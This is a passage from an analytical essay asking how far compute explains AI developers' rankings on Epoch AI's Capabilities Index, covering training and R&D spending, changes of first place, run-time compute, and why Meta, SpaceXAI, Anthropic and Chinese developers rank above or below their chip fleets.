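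Epoch then estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the roughly $480 million spent on final training runs. For the other models, Epoch guessed the training compute and converted it into dollars.

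The total is the less certain of the two numbers because it comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The assumption about accounting matters less. If OpenAI spread the research bill over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would be 8% of it. If the whole bill was $1 billion, they would be 12%. In each case, OpenAI spent at least seven times as much on other research compute as on the runs that produced its released models.

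In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's fleet, or around 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to R&D in 2025. Epoch thinks Google DeepMind plausibly had more, on the order of a million, because Google's own chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, which implies that 60% of its fleet, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents, went to R&D. OpenAI's fleet was almost one and a half times the size of Anthropic's, but on these figures its research compute was only about a quarter larger.

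Ranking developers by R&D compute instead of total compute makes the match with benchmark scores slightly worse. If experiments were the reason for the match, it should have improved. With Google DeepMind first, OpenAI second and the other three in their previous order, the coefficient is 0.8 for December 2025 and 0.7 for June 2026. This is a weak test, because the R&D shares of Meta and SpaceXAI are unknown and Google's is largely a guess.

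Experiments are also easier to copy than chips. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from publications, rumors and its rivals' products. It can then skip much of the exploration and should spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax, which has the largest share of the three companies with data, fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to test the prediction well. To the extent that followers can copy, a large research budget gives a temporary lead, and the link between fleet size and rank should be weaker among developers further behind the frontier. The results of the four Chinese developers are consistent with that.

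### Does leading pay for the chips?

The correlation could also arise because ranking high helps a developer get more compute. A developer with the best model attracts customers and investors, and can spend their money on compute.

There is a good deal of evidence that successful models bring in revenue and funding, which developers then spend on compute. OpenAI started the AI boom with ChatGPT in 2022, when its computing fleet was a small fraction of today's, and its power capacity then grew almost tenfold in two years. Epoch AI attributes the rising compute of OpenAI and Anthropic to their revenue and the funding that followed it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Its compute spending was expected to double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

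Some of that money let a higher-ranked developer rent chips from a lower-ranked one. SpaceX, whose own AI lab ranked last of the five in June, rented its first Memphis data center to Anthropic in May 2026. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips to Google for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Epoch thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason chip rental prices rose by about 30% that year, which also made compute more expensive for everyone ranked behind them.

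Revenue did not cover the cost of compute, though. Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $6.8 billion on compute. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 2.7 and 6.8 times their revenue on R&D compute alone, according to the financial documents they published when they went public. Investors paid the difference, betting on future models as well as rewarding past ones. A company that investors expect to lead can therefore get chips before it leads.

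Timing should help separate the two explanations. If compute raises scores, fleet size should predict later scores, and the reverse should hold if scores attract compute. The table gives the relevant figures.

| Developer | Best ECI, end of 2024 | Fleet growth during 2025 | Rise in best ECI, December 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 | 4.5× | 6.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 136.3 | 3.8× | 1.6 |
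| Anthropic | 134.3 | 5.7× | 11.4 |
| Meta | 127.5 | 4.0× | 21.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 130.8 | 3.0× | 1.8 |

Developers' benchmark scores at the end of 2024 have a correlation of 0.9 with the size of their compute fleets at the end of 2025, while fleet size at the end of 2024 has a correlation of only 0.6 with scores at the end of 2025. This favors the idea that success attracts compute.

Changes over time favor the view that compute leads to success rather than the reverse. If success attracted compute, the developers with the highest scores at the end of 2024 should have expanded fastest in 2025, but the coefficient is only 0.3. Google DeepMind, which was second by score, grew more slowly than Meta, which was last. The developers whose fleets grew fastest in 2025 tended to gain the most points in the following six months, with a coefficient of 0.6. Anthropic's fleet grew fastest in 2025, when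 the company was still in third place, and it then rose to second.

With five developers, none of these coefficients is precise enough to decide the question, and both effects may well be real. Meta's large gain is also partly a recovery from an unusually low starting point. Google and Meta are more informative cases because their labs use the chips of parent companies with huge advertising businesses, so neither needed a high ranking to afford its fleet. Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the existence of its search business, and Meta spent heavily on its lab in 2025 after Llama 4 scored poorly. For these two companies, falling behind was a reason to spend more, which would weaken the correlation between fleet and rank.

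Comparing these developers is the closest thing to a fair test of what compute does on its own. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had the second-largest fleet and the second-highest score. Meta had about 60% as much compute as OpenAI and scored almost 22 points lower. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a training-compute gap of that size would account for about 2 points. Six months later Meta was less than 7 points behind, so most of its deficit came from something it could fix in half a year.

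## When first place changes hands, is compute the reason?

Usually nobody outside the companies can tell. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) passed from one developer to another eleven times between March 2023 and November 2026, and each time outsiders lacked a training-compute estimate for at least one of the two models. The indirect evidence points to better training methods and more run-time compute more often than to larger training runs. In the clearest case, OpenAI took first place with GPT-5, which used far less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model.

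### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. In early July 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leaders since GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads was o1's, at 98 days.

The table extends the list to November 2026. Scores down to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's September 1, 2026 data, and the last two come from later editions of the index.

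| Model | Developer | Took the lead | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 14, 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Feb 29, 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Apr 9, 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Jun 20, 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 12, 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
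| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Mar 25, 2025 | 144.6 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 10, 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 7, 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Nov 18, 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
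| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 5, 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 5, 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Sep 3, 2026 | 166 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Nov 9, 2026 | 174 | |

OpenAI held first place for 1,014 of the 1,269 days between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, or 80%. Anthropic held it for 210 days and Google DeepMind for 45. Meta and SpaceXAI have never led.

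The list can change retroactively because Epoch applies its current scores to past release dates and counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. In June, ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In Epoch's July count, GPT-5.5 Pro still led by 161.3 to 161.0, and in the September data Fable 5 was ahead again.

The September data also contain 17 leaders after GPT-4, but probably not the same 17. Fable 5 is new to the list, and Claude Opus 4.6 has apparently dropped off. Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.8 points on the July scores but is 0.1 points behind it on the September scores.

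The most recent entries are the least certain. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* gives Astra's launch score as 169, up from a previous record of 163, while Lee later reported 166. Claude Fable 5.1 came out two days before Astra and may have led until Astra's release. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page lists a new Bayesian method for calculating the index, published on November 4, so some of the gap between 166 and 174 may come from the change in method. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks second on its own index.

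### Changes between developers

Of the 17 changes in first place up to June 2026, eight were OpenAI overtaking itself and nine moved the lead from one developer to another. The lead has passed between developers twice more since then. Counting Opus 4.6 as a leader for part of a day raises the June figure from nine to eleven. The total to November is the same whether or not Opus 5.5 edged ahead of Astra in September, because if it did, Anthropic took the lead with that model instead of with Fable 5.2.

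| Date | New leader | Previous leader | Margin (ECI points) | Known training compute (FLOP) | Least likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 0.3 | GPT-4: 2.1e25 | Run-time compute |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 | None | Run-time compute |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 1.2 | None | Run-time compute |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | None | A larger run |
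| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | 2.0 | None | Unclear |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | o3: probably under 6e25 | Unclear |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | None | Unclear |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | None | Unclear |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | None | Unclear |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | None | Run-time compute |
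| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Not comparable | None | Unclear |

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

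GPT-4 and GPT-5 both held first place, and GPT-5 is estimated to have used only about three times as much training compute. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the extra compute accounts for 4 or 5 of those points. The rest came from better methods, including reasoning training, and from letting the model think for longer at run time.

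None of the three largest known training runs of 2025 took first place. Grok 4 came closest, scoring 146.9 in July, when o3-pro led with 147.5. xAI's earlier Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both well behind o1.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a training run that Epoch estimates at 3.8e26 FLOP, about 18 times GPT-4's. The model scored 137.6, a record for models that answer without reasoning first. But o1 had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier, so GPT-4.5 never led. In August OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was trained with an estimated 6.6e25 FLOP.

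GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index with about a sixth of the compute. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If that relationship held, GPT-5 could handle tasks five or six times as long as GPT-4.5 could.

At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4.5 should have been about 7 points ahead, so GPT-5's other advantages added roughly 19 points. The compute figures behind this calculation are uncertain. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate "Speculative", meaning it could be off by much more than a factor of six, but still considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 took more compute.

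The evidence on GPT-4.5 alone doesn't support the conclusion that the larger run failed. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, fits benchmark performance to pre-training compute across eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of 2024 and which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The analysis assumes that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and finds GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it.

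The ECI scores show a similar pattern, with one oddity. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, and 18 times the compute should account for 11.3 of them. Two years of better methods should have added more than the remaining 0.1. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the close match may be a coincidence. Another possible explanation is that much of the recent progress in methods came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have.

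OpenAI had a more practical reason to be disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". GPT-4.5 scored 3 points higher than that model on the ECI. A developer that cares mostly about coding could reasonably consider a model a failure even if it ranked above its rival on a general index.

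Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run mainly to the relative costs of pre-training and post-training, the stage that follows it. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch's round numbers, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only another $4 million and, with the new reinforcement-learning methods, help at least as much.

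Reasoning training improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, so $22 million of training could match $202 million. These numbers are illustrative, because GPT-4.5 probably cost nearer $390 million and the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but OpenAI could also have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got a still better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive for a large model. It also requires good tasks, which take time to design, and many experiments to find settings that work. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 was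 an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

Epoch reconstructed all this from the outside. I find the cost argument stronger because it would apply to any developer at the time. The argument about deadlines depends on guesses about what OpenAI could have finished by August.

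OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so it doesn't conclude that compute had stopped mattering. That inference about total compute is weaker than the one about the final runs, because the $9 billion covers all of OpenAI's research for the year and nobody has published GPT-5's share.

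The gains that took little compute were also temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that reinforcement-learning compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started with a hundredth of pre-training's compute would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling its compute would then take about as much as tripling pre-training's. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public estimate of its compute to check the forecast against.

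### Paying for rank at run time

Reasoning training also gave developers a second way to use compute to raise benchmark scores. They can let a reasoning model write more before it answers, or make more than one attempt, without retraining it.

The shift to reasoning models began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, and every leader since then has been a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since that date, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The first step was the biggest, with o1-mini beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. Each of the three earlier changes between developers had been worth about a point or less. o1-mini also scored slightly higher than the bigger o1-preview.

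OpenAI's "Pro" models best show the effect of run-time compute alone, if (as seems likely) each is the standard model with more computing time per answer. In the September data, the Pro version's advantage has grown considerably.

| Generation | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
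| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

Three ECI points are worth about as much as doubling the training compute. Even so, removing all the Pro models from the September data changes only the margins, not which developers take first place or when. GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro by 0.25 points instead of 2, and Fable 5 would have beaten GPT-5.5 by almost 4 points instead of 0.8. In the July edition, though, OpenAI was first only because of GPT-5.5 Pro.

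Most developers also let users choose how much effort a model spends. The ECI doesn't show the effect of this choice, because Epoch gives each model one score across its settings. GPT-5.5, for example, is listed at 158.6 for both low and the highest effort. Artificial Analysis scores settings separately, and the top models on its index are set at or near maximum effort. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, all at maximum reasoning, and that they differed more in cost than in capability.

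Some of these runs have become very expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65. It wrote 275 million tokens, almost four times the median, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. In September, SentiSense reported $9.18 per task for Fable 5.1 and $4.72 for GPT-6 Astra. The index has evidently changed since then (Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the September version), so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, the cost per task rose even though Anthropic had cut the price per token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than Fable 5.1 cost.

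A developer doesn't need a huge fleet to supply this run-time compute. At $40 per million, Fable 5.2's 275 million output tokens would cost a customer $11,000, which any company in the ranking could easily afford. A large fleet matters when millions of users want the same 45-minute answers. Run-time compute can therefore raise a model's rank without showing much about how many chips its developer has.

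A model can also rank high without higher run-time spending. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its index at about 40% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures from simulations, and minutes only roughly track compute, but they suggest that Astra was better for reasons other than longer thinking.

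### What the public data can decide

Extra run-time compute fairly clearly explains two of the changes within OpenAI, from o3 to o3-pro and from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. These are also among the smallest gains on the list.

Of the eleven times the lead passed from one developer to another, only o1-mini's has a reasonably clear explanation. A larger training run would have needed more than five times the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce its 6.6-point lead, which is hard to believe of a model that OpenAI released as the small version. Reasoning training and run-time compute produced the lead together, and there is little point in separating their contributions, because the training made the extra run-time compute useful.

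The public data aren't enough to tell whether compute was the reason for the other ten changes. In the first three, none of the models reasoned at length, so run-time compute wasn't the reason. But only GPT-4 has a compute estimate among the models involved, and a larger training run and better methods would explain the changes equally well.

OpenAI reported using ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and the increase probably helped o3 pass Gemini 2.5 Pro. But o3's total training compute was still small next to GPT-4.5's, and Google has published nothing that would show how Gemini compared. There is even less evidence about the role of compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5.

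Given its costs, GPT-6 Astra probably didn't win by spending more at run time, which leaves a larger training run or better methods. Epoch's forecast favors a larger training run, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI did. Fable 5.2 seems to have won by spending more at run time, since it spent so much on each task. But Anthropic also describes it as an upgraded model, and separating the effect of the upgrade from that of the spending would require comparing its scores with its rivals' at equal token budgets.

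Better disclosure would help only to a limited extent. The median margin in the nine changes up to June 2026 was 2 ECI points, equivalent to about 1.7 times as much training compute. Epoch's best label, "Confident", allows a threefold error, equivalent to about 4 points. Even if Epoch had published "Confident" estimates for every model in the table, the error in a single estimate could have been as large as the whole margin in every change except o1-mini's.

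## Why do some developers rank above or below their compute?

Meta and SpaceXAI have ranked lower than their chips would suggest, while Anthropic and several Chinese developers have ranked higher. Part of each mismatch comes from comparing a score with the wrong compute figure, such as the size of a fleet the company assembled after training the model. Of the causes proposed for the rest, learning from rivals' models and methods has the most evidence. Differences in staff and training data are plausible causes but mostly conjecture. The idea that some companies use too many of their chips to serve users, leaving too few for development, fits the cases badly.

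The table shows how far behind the ECI leader each developer's model was on its release day, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and rounded to whole points.

| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Model from 2025 | Points behind | Model from 2026 | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 996,000 | Llama 4 Maverick (April) | 12 | Muse Spark (April) | 3 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4 (July) | Under 1 | Grok 4.3 Beta (April) | 9 |
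| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 4 | Claude Fable 5 (June) | Under 1 |
| DeepSeek | No estimate | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December) | 7 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) | 12 |

### Meta had the chips but trained a small model

A shortage of chips doesn't explain the score of 133 for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best model until April 2026. When Maverick came out in April 2025, Meta's lab had far fewer than the million H100-equivalents it had that December. But according to Epoch AI, Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models by late 2024. At 30 to 50% of peak speed, that cluster could perform the 2.2e24 FLOP recorded for Maverick in 12 to 21 hours. Meta had used 17 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s.

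Maverick did not do badly for its size. DeepSeek-R1 took 3.5e24 FLOP and scored 139.7 three months earlier, but R1 was a reasoning model and Maverick was not. Reasoning training added about 9 ECI points, as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and R1's extra compute added about 2 more. After subtracting these and allowing for three months of better methods, one would expect Maverick to score about 130. It is unclear why a company with so many chips released such a small model without reasoning training. The usual explanation is poor decisions and internal organization, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

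Epoch had to guess how Meta divided its chips between its AI lab and its core business, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to the core business. If the low end of Epoch's range is right, the lab had 606,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as many as SpaceXAI, which would make Meta's fifth place that December unsurprising.

After Llama 4, Meta hired researchers from its rivals at very high salaries and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a data company. Its lab's chip fleet grew fourfold during 2025. Muse Spark then scored 154.6, a gain of almost 22 points for Meta in a year when the record rose by 13.

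Meta's gain is the best evidence that staff matter, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes. Four times the training compute would add about 5 points, and reasoning training would add about 9 if Muse Spark had it, as nearly all strong models of 2026 did. Together they would more than account for the extra 9 points Meta gained. The new researchers may be why Meta could use its chips well, but its staff, chips and training method all changed within the same year, and Muse Spark's training compute is unknown.

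### SpaceXAI had big runs and a small fleet

According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's sites near Memphis, was the world's largest AI data center from September 2024 until a site that Amazon built for Anthropic passed it in June 2025. The company, then called xAI, released Grok 3 in that period and Grok 4 just after it. Both were among the largest known training runs, but the company's total computing fleet was probably the smallest of the five American developers'. Its rank on the ECI, fourth at the end of 2025 and fifth six months later, is low for the size of its training runs but about what its fleet would suggest.

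xAI may rank below its compute because it put too much of that compute into final training runs. At the usual 30 to 50% of peak speed, Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP would keep 200,000 H100s busy for two to three months. GPT-5's estimated 6.6e25 FLOP would take OpenAI's mid-2025 fleet, roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents, only two or three days. A developer that uses its fleet for months on one model has less compute left for the experiments that improve its methods. This explanation is conjecture, because Epoch labels both compute estimates "Speculative" and SpaceXAI has not said how it divides its chips between final runs and experiments.

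SpaceXAI's chip fleet tripled during 2025, but Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 in April 2026, less than 2 points above Grok 4. The record rose by about 10 points between the two models. Among the five developers, SpaceXAI is the clearest counterexample to the idea that adding compute raises a developer's rank.

Serving users can't explain Grok's lag. In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which it could not have done if its own users had needed the whole fleet. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the larger site. The rental can't explain the lag either, because Grok 4.3 Beta came out before the deal.

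### Anthropic was never far behind on compute

Anthropic's rise is less surprising than its rank of third by compute fleet suggests. In June 2026, its Fable 5 scored slightly below or slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, depending on the edition of the ECI. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68% as much compute as OpenAI. If the two companies' training compute differed in the same proportion, OpenAI's advantage would amount to 1.5 ECI points, or less than six weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A slightly better method or a better-timed release could make up for that.

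The compute that Anthropic ordered in 2026 mostly arrived too late to explain Fable 5's score. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt that will pay for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. The money is due in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the racks arrive, and by August deployment had only begun. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Anthropic signed the SpaceX deal a month before Fable 5 came out, so it probably trained the model mostly on chips it already had. By November, when Fable 5.2 set a new record, Anthropic was spending far more on compute and its fleet may have been close to OpenAI's.

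Anthropic is also the best test of whether serving users holds a developer back, because demand for its models grew fastest. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages, and Anthropic scheduling its training around peak hours. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signaled that he would rather lose customers for a while than risk bankrupting the company by buying too much compute. Anthropic still drew almost level with OpenAI, which is evidence against heavy use lowering a developer's rank. However, Anthropic might have pulled ahead with fewer customers.

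Better methods are the obvious remaining explanation, but the case for them rests only on eliminating the others. In the Axios article, Peter Gostev of the ranking site Arena AI suggests that any new breakthrough "probably came from throwing more compute at it". Fable 5's training compute is unknown, so we can't rule that out from public information.

### Chinese developers follow at a distance

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with an estimated 9.7e24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight and a half months earlier with about seven times as much compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-5 should have been 7 or 8 points ahead. DeepSeek's later release should have made up about 5 of those points, if DeepSeek benefited from the industry's improved methods. The remaining 2 or 3 points are well within the error of the two compute estimates, so DeepSeek's score is roughly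 what one would expect from a competent developer with its compute and release date.

The comparison with Grok 4 is more striking, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost 3 points higher with about a fiftieth of the compute. But DeepSeek's result is close to what one would expect from GPT-5's compute and score, so the surprise is mostly how low Grok 4 scored for its compute. DeepSeek was also still behind the frontier, as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released the day before, scored 12 points higher.

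Several organizations have measured how long Chinese or open-weight models take to match the leaders. The two groups only partly overlap, since Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max is Chinese but closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight but American.

| Models compared with the frontier | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models on the ECI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models on the ECI, earlier Epoch estimate | Before 2026 | 3 months, 7 points |
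| Open-weight models on the ECI, later Epoch estimate | Since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese open-weight models, UK AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Chinese open-weight models, UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI's earlier and later figures suggest that the lag for open-weight models grew slightly, while the UK institute's figures, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, suggest that it shrank. The two sources use different tests and periods, so a change of a month or two means little.

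Epoch's estimates of the gap in points and in months also don't match. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close, not four. This may be because open models are closest to the frontier when they come out, while the average gap in points includes the months when closed models pull away again. Individual models can lag longer than the average. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June 2026, still below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out seven months earlier.

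Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch in July 2026. But a joint US-UK assessment found it well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

### How much comes from copying

Developers with less compute can close part of the gap by copying their rivals. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, reproducing their innovations, and training on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation is the most studied of the three.

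There is good evidence that distillation works. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a popular math test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Distillation is especially useful now because the leaders use so much compute for reinforcement learning, and a follower can train on the finished reasoning without repeating the failed attempts.

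The evidence that Chinese developers distill American models comes mostly from American companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. That averages 36 million per firm, 45 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's test. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for tighter controls on both chips and distillation, and several leading Chinese developers dispute that their progress depends on distillation. There is also independent evidence. Chinese models' outputs measurably resemble those of American models, and some Chinese models occasionally identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The misidentification is weak evidence, because a model could also pick it up from chatbot-written text on the web.

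Anthropic has at least risked revenue to act on its view. It says its new defenses reduce the data that distillers get by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the two countries on the ECI and found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

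Such an estimate depends on how many ECI points extra compute is assumed to add. If each tenfold increase adds 9 points, a 16-fold advantage adds about 11, or nine months of progress at the recent rate. That would leave less than three months unexplained instead of six and a half. The unexplained part would also include everything else that helps Chinese models on the ECI, such as homegrown methods and any extra tuning for benchmarks.

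ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A developer a few months behind can use methods that others have proven, buy the same specialized training data more cheaply, read its rivals' blog posts or steal their secrets. Drafting fits the Chinese record better than distillation alone does, because developers that draft should stay close to the leader but never pass it. It also fits Meta's quick recovery but doesn't explain how Anthropic took first place. SpaceXAI could draft as easily as Meta and still fell back, so catching up isn't automatic, though it may take less compute than leading, as the estimates of catch-up efficiency suggest.

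ChinaTalk's argument implies a testable prediction. If American developers held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap between the best models on each side should barely change.

### Export controls as a test

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips without directly changing Chinese developers' methods, so they look like an experiment on how compute affects rank. If compute largely determines rank, Chinese models should fall behind as the controls tighten.

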